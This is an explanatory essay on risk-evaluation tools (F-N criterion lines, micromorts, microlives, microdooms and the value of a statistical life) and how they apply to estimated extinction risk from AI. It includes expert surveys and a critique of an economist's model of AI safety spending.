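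Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, gives an example where the opposite conclusion seems right. He describes three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths:

- a one in a million chance that 200 million people die
- a 50% chance that 400 people die
- the certain death of 200 people

Sunstein would prioritize the first problem. He argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population at the time, would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200. He also worries that governments might give that problem the lowest priority because people tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

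The best argument for Sunstein's view is that large disasters do damage that a count of deaths leaves out. Jongejan notes that the larger an accident is, the more it can impair a community's ability to function. Rheinberger and Treich add that an extreme disaster could destroy the institutions people rely on afterwards. Courts probably wouldn't operate after a large asteroid impact, for example, and the Maldives could not fully insure against the loss of its islands.

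An analyst could accept this argument and still count every death equally, by adding the harm from closed hospitals, hunger and lawlessness separately. Where that is too difficult, a steeper line is a rough substitute. But this harm probably rises sharply once a disaster overwhelms the hospitals or the government, so it gives little reason to treat an accident with ten deaths as 100 times as bad as an accident with one.

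### Cutoffs at large death tolls

A sloping line never rules out an accident, however many people it would kill. Some regulators therefore add a cutoff. On Hong Kong's upper line, the limit for 1,000 deaths would be one in a million per year, but the cutoff reduces it to one in a billion. Flanders, in Belgium, has a stricter cutoff. A site exceeds the criterion if its curve extends beyond a maximum number of casualties, however unlikely the accident is.

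Critics of the Flemish rule say it is illogical to calculate probabilities and then ignore them. Some also object that a company gets no credit for making the worst accident less likely. Schaerlaekens (2025), who works for the Flemish government, defends the rule in *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use*, using three principles from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Under these principles, a planner should first dismiss extremely remote possibilities, then avoid catastrophes, and only then minimise expected deaths. Schaerlaekens treats a realistic accident with more than 1,000 casualties as an avoidable catastrophe.

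Under these principles, the main question is which accidents are realistic. If an analyst dismisses the worst accident as too remote, the site can pass without becoming any safer. Schaerlaekens wants analysts to state which scenarios they have included. The dispute over Hong Kong's aviation fuel depot, where analysts had left out the sudden loss of a full tank, shows how much this choice can matter.

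The 2003 guidelines of the Australian National Committee on Large Dams use a more lenient cutoff. For existing dams, the limit falls with a slope of 1 until it reaches 1 in 100,000 per year at 100 deaths, and then stays level. The committee doubted that engineers could assure a lower frequency with the knowledge they had. The level limit allows a dam failure that would kill 10,000 people to be as frequent as one that would kill 100.

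The Dutch line has no cutoff. Whether this affects expected deaths depends on the slope. If a site's curve lies exactly on a line of slope 1 up to a largest accident of Nmax deaths, its expected deaths per year are:

E = C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/Nmax)

With a slope of 2, each fraction has N² in the denominator instead. If C is 0.001, the expected deaths per 1,000 years are:

| Largest accident | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
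|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 deaths | 7.5 | 1.64 |
| 1 million deaths | 14.4 | 1.64 |
| 8 billion deaths | 23.4 | 1.64 |

With a slope of 1, expected deaths per year rise without limit, by about 2.3C each time the largest possible accident becomes ten times larger. A cutoff at 1,000 deaths removes about two-thirds of the expected deaths that the line would allow if it continued to 8 billion. With a slope of 2, expected deaths per year approach 1.64C, and the same cutoff makes almost no difference.

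### Extending the lines to extinction

The same formulas give a limit for an event that kills all 8 billion people alive. The invented extinction case, at 5 in 10,000 per year, exceeds every such limit:

| Limit | Highest yearly frequency allowed for 8 billion deaths | How many times the extinction case exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Australian limit for existing dams | 1 in 100,000 | 50 |
| Hong Kong's cutoff | 1 in a billion | 500,000 |
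| British line | 1.3 in a trillion | 400 million |
| C = 0.001, slope 1 | 1.3 in 10 trillion | 4 billion |
| C = 0.001, slope 2 | 1.6 in 10²³ | 32 billion billion |

The results differ so much that the exact factor means very little. Regulators chose these lines for single sites, and probably none considered extinction when choosing a slope. The experiments on catastrophe aversion can't justify extending the lines that far either, since most stopped below 1,000 deaths.

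Nobody could check whether a technology met the lower limits. With a slope of 1 and C = 0.001, the line allows one extinction in 8 trillion years, which is almost 600 times the age of the universe. By the rule of three, humans' survival for roughly 300,000 years supports an upper bound no tighter than about 1 in 100,000 per year on extinction from natural causes. Even this evidence is biased, because nobody would be here to study the record if humans had died out.

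The extension is still useful for comparing the extinction case with ordinary accidents. A line of slope 1 would need a C of 4 million to allow the extinction case, and it would then also allow 4 million fatal accidents a year. For comparison, about 1.2 million people a year die on the world's roads. A regulator who rejected 4 million fatal accidents a year would therefore have to reject the extinction case too, even without any catastrophe aversion.

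Rescher's first principle doesn't exclude the extinction case either, if the estimate is right. Schaerlaekens cites suggested thresholds, ranging from 1 in 10,000 to one in a billion, below which an individual risk is too small to matter. In the extinction case, each person's yearly risk is 5 in 10,000, which is above all of these thresholds. But the case's frequency is only a degree of belief, so someone who thinks extinction from AI is practically impossible could still dismiss it.

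### Whether losing everyone is worse than losing almost everyone

Criterion lines set almost the same frequency limit for a disaster that kills 99% of humanity as for one that kills everyone. With a slope of 1, the limit for the first is 1% higher, and with a slope of 2 it is 2% higher. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

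His reason was that extinction also destroys the future. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. The survivors of the first war might eventually rebuild, but the second would leave nobody to do so. Suppose that without a disaster 100 million people would be born every year for the next million years, or 100 trillion people. The 1% chance of extinction in the invented case would then mean an expected loss of a trillion future lives, as well as 80 million expected deaths. Parfit also thought extinction would end the progress of science, the arts and morality, so his argument does not rest only on adding up future happiness.

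One objection is that people who are never born lose nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about making people happy, not about making happy people. On this view, the second war is worse mainly because it kills the last 1%. Parfit's strong reply is that major policies also change who is born. If today's governments ruined the environment, the people born later might owe their existence to the policies that ruined it, and so would not have been made worse off by them. A morality that considers only harm to particular people would find little wrong with this, which most people find hard to accept.

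Others doubt that the future would be as long or as good as Parfit's argument needs. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, it would survive four more centuries on average, so preventing one extinction would save much less than a million years. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that a high risk of extinction makes preventing any one disaster less valuable, unless the risk will soon fall and stay low. And if future lives contained more suffering than happiness, counting them would make extinction look better.

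The gap between the two wars could also be smaller than Parfit supposed. If the survivors of the first war had only a 50% chance of rebuilding civilisation, that war would destroy about half of the expected future.

These objections leave a lot of room for disagreement about how much worse extinction is, but a regulator who accepts even a small part of Parfit's argument would need a separate limit for extinction. A steeper line can't express the difference, because the slope would have to be about 229 to make the limit for killing everyone just ten times stricter than the limit for killing 99% of people.

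## Stating the risk to one person in micromorts and microlives

Someone deciding whether to go skydiving wants to know their own chance of dying, which an F-N curve doesn't show. The usual unit for this is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death for one person. Stanford professor Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis (the study of how to choose well under uncertainty), introduced it in 1979. It lets people express very small probabilities as numbers that are easy to say and add.

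### How analysts calculate the everyday figures

For most activities, the analyst divides the number of deaths by the amount of exposure and multiplies by a million. The British Parachute Association counted 41 deaths in 4,864,268 jumps between 1994 and 2013:

41 / 4,864,268 × 1,000,000 ≈ 8 micromorts per jump

| Activity | Record | Micromorts |
|---|---|---|
| Living in England and Wales, all causes of death | 499,331 deaths among 56.6 million people in 2012 | 24 per day |
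| Living in England and Wales, non-natural causes only | 17,462 deaths among the same people | 0.8 per day |
| Scuba diving with a British club | 75 deaths in 14 million dives | 5 per dive |
| Parachuting in Britain | 41 deaths in 4.9 million jumps | 8 per jump |
| BASE jumping from a Norwegian cliff | 9 deaths in 20,850 jumps | 430 per jump |
| Climbing the Matterhorn | 213 deaths in about 75,000 ascents | 2,840 per ascent |

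The first two rows use figures from Britain's Office for National Statistics. Travelling about 370 miles by car, 44 by bicycle, 30 on foot or 9 by motorcycle carries a risk of one micromort, according to British road statistics.

The unit of exposure matters as much here as it does for reactors. Insured American divers face about 5 micromorts per dive but 164 per year.

Howard's original list mixed immediate deaths with deaths that usually come decades later. He assigned one micromort to spending three hours in a coal mine, because of accidents, and one to smoking 1.4 cigarettes, because of cancer and heart disease. In 2012 the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed the microlife for long-term risks like smoking. A microlife is half an hour of life expectancy, roughly a millionth of 57 years of adult life.

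Spiegelhalter estimated how many microlives a 35-year-old man loses or gains per day from various habits. Such a man loses 10 by smoking 15 to 24 cigarettes, loses one by watching two hours of television or eating a portion of red meat, and gains two from the first 20 minutes of exercise. The smoker loses five hours of life expectancy every day, as if he were ageing 29 hours a day instead of 24. These figures are averages for lifelong habits and assume that the habit causes the difference in lifespan, so they don't imply that eating one steak will bring a person's death forward by half an hour.

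Multiplying the chance of death by the life that the person would lose converts micromorts into microlives. Someone with 40 years left has about 21 million minutes, so a micromort shortens their life expectancy by 21 minutes, or 0.7 of a microlife. The loss is a whole microlife for someone with 57 years left, and only about five minutes for someone with ten. Two people on the same parachute course can therefore face the same number of micromorts but lose different amounts of life expectancy.

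### Where people use the units

Decision analysts use micromorts to compare small risks with the cost of avoiding them. Doctors have used them to explain the risks of treatment and to compare the risks at different stages of life. *The dangers of the day of birth* (2014), by Kate Walker and colleagues, puts a baby's risk of dying on its first day in England and Wales at 430 micromorts. Spiegelhalter and the journalist Michael Blastland introduced both units to a wider public in their book *The Norm Chronicles*.

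The microCOVID calculator, which a group of friends in San Francisco launched in 2020, adapted the micromort to infection. One microCOVID is a one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID-19. Users entered details of a plan, such as how many people would attend and whether they would wear masks, and compared the estimated risk with a budget. A typical budget was 10,000 microCOVIDs a year, or a 1% chance of infection.

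Like core damage frequency, the microCOVID measures the risk of an event that can lead to death, so the user still needs the chance that an infection kills. At the end of 2020, an infection carried a risk of about 100 micromorts for a 25-year-old and 46,000 for a 75-year-old. The same yearly budget therefore meant about 1 micromort for the younger person and 460 for the older one.

Few studies have directly tested how well people understand micromorts, but experiments on other ways of writing probabilities are relevant. Lisa Schwartz and colleagues (1997) asked American women to express a 1 in 1,000 chance as a percentage, and only about a fifth answered correctly. This supports using whole numbers of micromorts, which people don't have to convert. But large whole numbers can mislead too. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286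 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high. A risk of 10,000 micromorts may likewise sound worse than the equal risk of 1%. It is safest to use one format for every danger in a comparison.

### The extinction case and the limits for individuals

A 1% chance of extinction over 20 years gives each person 10,000 micromorts, or 500 a year (about 1.4 a day). The yearly figure is higher than the combined risk from accidents, violence and suicide in England and Wales, which was about 300 micromorts a year in 2012.

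The British nuclear limits for a member of the public are 100 micromorts a year, above which a risk is unacceptable, and 1 micromort a year, below which it is broadly acceptable. Dutch law also sets a limit of 1 micromort a year for homes near hazardous industrial sites, calculated for someone who stays outdoors at that location day and night. The extinction case, a 1% chance over 20 years, is five times the higher British limit and 500 times the lower one. Meeting those limits would require reducing the 20-year chance to 0.2% or 0.002%, respectively.

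In microlives, the same danger looks smaller. For someone with 40 years left, extinction at a random time in the next 20 years would take away 30 years on average. A 1% chance of this is an expected loss of 110 days, or about 0.7 microlives per day over the 20 years, which by Spiegelhalter's figures is about the same as smoking one or two cigarettes a day. The arithmetic is correct for one person's lifespan, but few people would accept it as a description of a 1% chance that everyone dies.

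### Surveys of AI researchers

The 1% is only an illustration. Many published estimates come from surveys, and the longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research project AI Impacts. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

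The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. In 2023 the same question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers give very high answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles in the 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more.

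Small changes to the question seem to affect the answers only modestly. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports similar medians for the four versions used in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the version. Answers about timing depend much more on the wording. In 2024, researchers gave 2042 as the median date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. A forecast of extinction that depends on when such machines arrive could inherit some of this inconsistency.

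The low response rate is a more serious problem. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as the others. They made up 51% of respondents, so the true median would then be below 10%, although about 26% of the researchers invited would still put the risk at 10% or more. A bias that large seems unlikely, because AI Impacts presents the survey as one about progress in AI, which gives worried researchers no obvious reason to reply more often.

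The bias may also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among people who answered a similar question at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, before the discussion began. Their answers mostly reflect who attends such an event.

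*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the survey question. The 10% figure matches the latest human median, but this adds little evidence. The models learned from human writing, including coverage of earlier surveys, so they are probably repeating published opinions.

### Forecasting tournaments and other estimates

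In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 and spent months trying to persuade each other. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's result for AI as near 3%, but that was the AI specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and the discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

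In late spring 2026 the institute asked about a different event, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. If such a catastrophe killed exactly 10% of people, a 1% chance of it would give the average person 1,000 micromorts, instead of the 10,000 if it killed everyone.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, sets an even lower bar for catastrophe. The experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if current practices continued, but "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. A 10% chance of a million deaths is 12.5 micromorts for the average person, compared with 100,000 for a 10% chance of extinction and none for a purely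 financial loss.

Some of the highest estimates come from individual AI safety researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of AI systems smarter than humans. Roman Yampolskiy puts p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In the same article, Yann LeCun calls any number a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

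### How disagreement carries over into micromorts

Multiplying a probability of extinction by a million converts it into micromorts, so any error or disagreement about the probability changes the result in the same proportion. If one expert estimates a 1% chance over 20 years and another estimates 10%, their estimates are equivalent to 500 and 5,000 micromorts a year.

| Estimate | Probability | Period | Micromorts per person | Micromorts per year |
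|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | to 2100 | 3,800 | about 50 |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% | to 2100 | 30,000 | about 380 |
| Extinction case | 1% | 20 years | 10,000 | 500 |
| AI researchers, 2024, lower quartile | 1% | none given | up to 10,000 | unknown |
| AI researchers, 2024, median | 10% | none given | up to 100,000 | unknown |
| AI researchers, 2024, upper quartile | 25% | none given | up to 250,000 | unknown |
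| Hubinger | over 10% | 10 years | over 100,000 | over 10,000 |
| Irving | about 50% | none given | about 500,000 | unknown |

The yearly figures assume that the danger is spread evenly over the period. For the 2024 survey, the conversion gives only an upper limit, for two reasons. The question has no deadline, so some of the probability may concern a time when everyone now alive has died of something else. It also includes permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. Headlines about the 2023 survey often left out disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

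The superforecasters' estimate of 50 micromorts a year is below the British maximum of 100, so a regulator who believed it would treat the risk as tolerable if nobody could reasonably reduce it further. The specialists' estimate of 380 is above the maximum, so a regulator who believed it would have to call the risk unacceptable. Both estimates exceed the broadly acceptable level of 1 micromort a year, so the disagreement does not matter under that limit. Hubinger's figure of 10,000 micromorts a year is higher than the average risk of death from all causes in England and Wales, which is about 8,800.

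Adding micromorts becomes inaccurate for risks this large. The unit is convenient because small risks can simply be added, so ten parachute jumps come to about 80 micromorts. But two independent dangers of 500,000 micromorts each would add up to a million, or certain death, although the chance of dying from at least one is 75%.

### What the conversion hides

Suppose an analyst reports that a technology gives everyone on Earth one micromort. With 8 billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths. It could mean that about 8,000 people will die in separate accidents, or that there is a one-in-a-million chance of everyone dying together. The risk to each person is one micromort in both cases, and any other measure of individual risk would also be the same for both.

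This makes an individual limit a poor safeguard against extinction. A risk of 99 micromorts a year would be just under the British maximum. If it were a risk of extinction, there would be about a 0.2% chance over 20 years that everyone dies and all later generations are lost. That amounts to 16 million expected deaths, not counting the later generations.

Measuring a risk in micromorts also leaves out whether the person agreed to it. The insured divers' risk of 164 micromorts a year would be unacceptable if a reactor imposed it on its neighbours, but the divers chose to dive and can stop.

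Two figures in micromorts can also rest on different evidence. With 41 deaths on record, the 95% confidence interval for British parachuting runs from about 6 to 11 micromorts per jump, assuming the deaths were independent. The middle half of the answers in the 2024 survey runs from 1% to 25%, which convert to at most 10,000 and 250,000 micromorts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that in an AI laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Writing it as 100,000 micromorts makes it look as if it were based on counted deaths. An analyst who converts such an estimate should at least convert the whole range.

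### Microdooms

Some people who work on existential risk use microdooms to measure risk to humanity as a whole rather than to one person. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. Nikola Jurkovic used the unit in *Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, to estimate how much one more person working on AI safety would reduce the risk. Others in the same community count in hundredths of a percentage point, each equal to 100 microdooms.

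If the catastrophe is extinction, one microdoom gives everyone alive one micromort. But 8,000 deaths in scattered accidents also average one micromort per person, and they amount to zero microdooms. If the catastrophe is permanent disempowerment, a microdoom may involve no deaths.

The extinction case amounts to 10,000 microdooms. If 1,000 researchers together eliminated that risk, they would avert an average of ten microdooms each. One more researcher would probably avert fewer, because the first thousand would already have done the most useful work. Someone choosing a career needs to know the effect of joining, which the average probably overstates.

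Microdooms are also no easier to estimate than p(doom). Suppose a safety project removes a thousandth of the existing risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% will estimate that the project removes 10 microdooms, and someone who puts it at 10% will estimate 100. They can still agree on which of two such projects is better, because the starting estimate multiplies both results equally, but they may disagree about whether either project is worth its cost.

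## Putting a price on a reduced risk of death

A regulator who knows how many micromorts a safety measure would remove still has to decide whether the measure is worth its cost. Economists compare the reduction in risk with the cost by using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death.

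Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $100 to remove it. On average one of them would have died, and together they would pay:

100,000 × $100 = $10 million

The VSL is therefore $10 million, or $10 per micromort. Nobody in the group has agreed to die for $10 million or knows whose life the money will save. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2017), part of its guidelines, makes the same point about pollution rules, which slightly lower many people's risk of death without guaranteeing any one person's survival.

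### How economists find the rate

Wage studies compare the pay of workers whose jobs are similar except for the danger. If a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death pays $1,000 a year more, the VSL is $1,000 × 10,000 = $10 million. Real jobs differ in many ways, so economists fit an equation to data on thousands of workers:

yearly wage = a + b × yearly risk of death + effects of education, experience, industry and so on

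The coefficient b is the VSL.

It is easy to get b wrong. Dangerous jobs are often dirty and noisy too, and if the equation leaves this out, b is too high because it includes pay for the dirt and noise. Highly skilled workers can get jobs that are both safer and better paid, which makes b too low if the equation doesn't fully account for skill. Workers may also misjudge the risk, and those who accept dangerous jobs may mind danger less than other people do. Journals are more likely to publish results that show a clear premium for risk, which raises the published average.

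Stated-preference surveys instead ask people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. A survey can cover retired people and diseases as well as workers and accidents, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. Those amounts also tend to rise too little with the size of the reduction. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk should pay nearly $200 to remove one twice as large. If the answer is $120, the VSL drops from $10 million to $6 million, and the survey gives no reason to prefer either figure.

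EPA's estimate rests on 17 wage studies and five surveys from 1974 to 1991, according to Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick's *Revisiting EPA's VSL* (2023). The agency adopted it in 1997 and has since adjusted it for inflation and rising incomes but not for new research, as Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* explains. Plenty of newer research exists, and Cropper and colleagues think it is good enough to support a revision. A 2025 OECD review compared 277 studies from 49 countries.

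EPA (2024) concedes that the ideal VSL would be specific to the people a policy affects and the kind of risk it reduces. The agency uses a general figure because it seldom has the time or money for a new study.

### From lost earnings to willingness to pay

Economists used to value a life by the earnings that would be lost if the person died. By that method, a retired person is worth nothing and a parent who looks after children at home is worth little. In a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, Thomas Schelling proposed asking what the people at risk would pay to be safer.

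American agencies were slow to adopt the VSL. In the early 1980s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a rule requiring employers to label dangerous chemicals. It valued the deaths avoided mainly by lost earnings, and the White House budget office rejected the rule because its costs appeared to exceed its benefits. The economist Kip Viscusi recalculated the benefits with a VSL, which made them about ten times larger, and the rule went ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* describes how agencies now routinely multiply the number of deaths a rule would prevent by a VSL, in analyses that a presidential order requires.

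In 1988, Britain's transport department switched from valuing prevented deaths by lost output to valuing them by people's willingness to pay for a lower risk. British officials call this figure the "value of a prevented fatality", a term less likely than "value of a statistical life" to suggest that someone has put a price on a person.

| | Official value of one expected death |
|---|---|
| EPA | $7.4 million in 2006 prices, or about $11.5 million in 2024 prices before any adjustment for higher incomes |
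| US Department of Transportation | $13.2 million for 2023 |
| British government | about £2 million |

A road barrier that costs $8 million per death avoided is therefore good value in the United States and poor value in Britain. Higher American incomes explain only part of the gap. The British figure derives from a small survey in the 1990s, while the American figures rely heavily on wage data.

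Small revisions can also change whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. *How to value life?* (MSNBC, 2008) reported that EPA's figure had fallen by $900,000 to $6.9 million. A rule that cost $7.5 million per death avoided would have passed before the change and failed after it.

### Whether older people should count for less

In 2002 the Bush administration tried out a value for people over 70 that was 38% lower than for younger adults. This would have greatly reduced the estimated benefits of cleaner air, because pollution kills mostly older people. EPA dropped the adjustment the next year after protests.

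The argument for adjusting the value of a statistical life by age is that older people have fewer years to lose. If the value is $10 million for someone with 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000, and the value for someone with ten years left would be $2.5 million. Economists call the yearly figure the value of a statistical life year.

The VSL is meant to reflect what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, and that amount does not shrink in proportion to the years they have left. A 75-year-old may have more savings than a 45-year-old and fewer other uses for them. A regulator who wants to count years of life can defend that as fair, but can't cite what people pay as evidence that each year is worth the same.

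### EPA's decision to stop pricing cleaner air

In January 2026 EPA issued new limits for gas-burning turbines. In its economic analysis of the rule, EPA (2026) said it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". Reductions in PM2.5 (fine particles) and ozone had previously accounted for most of the monetary benefits of many air rules.

EPA argues that its old estimates gave the public a "false sense of precision". It particularly criticises a shortcut that put a national average price on each ton of pollution, even though a ton does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. It also doubts the estimates of harm where the air already meets federal standards. EPA will keep counting tons of emissions, but it won't put a price on their effects until it trusts its models enough.

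EPA has not changed its VSL, although some headlines claimed that it now values a life at zero. It has stopped multiplying that value by the number of deaths its air rules would prevent, and in the turbine analysis it does not estimate those deaths. It mentions premature death only when describing what the pollutants can do. It does estimate the savings to turbine operators, at $34 million to $87 million by 2032 with a 3% discount rate.

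The turbine rule itself probably makes little difference to health. EPA estimates that yearly emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, could be up to 88 tons higher in 2027 and would be 15 to 296 tons lower in 2032. The precedent is more important because, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the new policy covers every proposal from EPA's air office.

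An EPA spokeswoman told Hirji, in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, that declining to price health effects is not the same as ignoring them. The law partly supports her, since the Clean Air Act mostly tells EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against health benefits in dollars, as lawyers explain in Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). But cost-benefit analyses help officials choose between options and defend the choice in public. In KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), the legal scholar Richard Revesz expects officials to find a harm easier to ignore when only the costs of preventing it are given in dollars.

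Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replies that EPA has published uncertainty ranges for decades and still puts dollar figures on costs, which are uncertain too. That reply is convincing, because doubt about a number is a reason to publish a wide range, and leaving the number out has the same effect as setting it to zero. The omitted benefits can be large. In 2024 EPA expected a stricter limit on fine particles to prevent up to 4,500 deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032, or about $10 million per death. Outside researchers have continued the calculations. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from November 2026, estimates the air-quality harm from repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

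### What the price implies for spending on AI safety

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the VSL to extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is spread over 20 years, this could justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year.

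The invented extinction case has this risk, so removing it would be worth $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. This method puts a price of zero on the invented quality-of-life case, because nobody dies in it.

Jones supports the figure by comparing it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is larger, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. He accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Another difficulty is that the deaths occurred despite the precautions, so 0.3% does not measure the risk that the lost output removed.

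The amount worth spending also depends on how much safety the money buys, and for this Jones builds a model. A typical person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. After a period of T years, humanity either dies out, with probability δ(x), or survives to enjoy a future worth V. The person chooses x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption, and β discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar does as much good in safety as in consumption:

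u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Nobody has data on how quickly spending would reduce the risk, so Jones assumes a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The initial risk is δ₀, φ is the share of it that spending could remove at most, and α sets how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. In his baseline, the initial risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The period is ten years, and the baseline gives no weight to future generations, who were central to Parfit's argument.

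| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5 | 0.56% |

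Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and optimal spending was at least 1% in 87% of the runs. From these results, he concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. "Most" here means most runs within the ranges he chose, since no evidence shows that every level of effectiveness is equally likely.

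### A problem with the model's arithmetic

The results are inconsistent with the $10 million value of a life used in the model. In the baseline, each American gives up 15.8% of consumption for ten years, or about $88,000 at the 2023 level, to reduce the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. That is about $27 million per expected death avoided. Jones puts the benefit of removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, yet removing two-thirds of it in the baseline costs 158% of a year's GDP.

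The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but measures spending as a share of a ten-year period, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. When both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same equations, so their averages are too high as well. Jones's conference slides from August 2025 repeat the baseline and the results.

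A simpler calculation avoids the problem. One microdoom means 340 expected American deaths, so at $10 million per death, removing it is worth $3.4 billion to the United States. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion. To be worth that much, the spending would have to remove about 900 microdooms, or 9% of a 1% risk. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would remove only about 3% of that risk. The spending would pay for itself if either the risk or the effect of the money were about three times greater, and many AI researchers put the risk above 3%.

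The case for spending more than people do now is much stronger. DT Next's *Future-proofing* reports an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on existential risk from AI in 2024. An extra $10 billion would be worthwhile for Americans alone if it removed three of the 10,000 microdooms in the extinction case. The first few billion dollars may also do much more good than Jones's curve implies, because researchers can start with the most promising projects. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones declined to name an exact figure but said the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim still holds after the correction that invalidates the figure of 8% of GDP.

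### Chevalier's comparison with asteroids

The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) comments on Jones's paper in *Existential AI risk*, which appears alongside it in the same economics project. She agrees that society should invest much more in reducing the danger, but doubts that the VSL shows what people will pay to prevent extinction. Workers and drivers reveal only what they would pay to reduce their own risk, so Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

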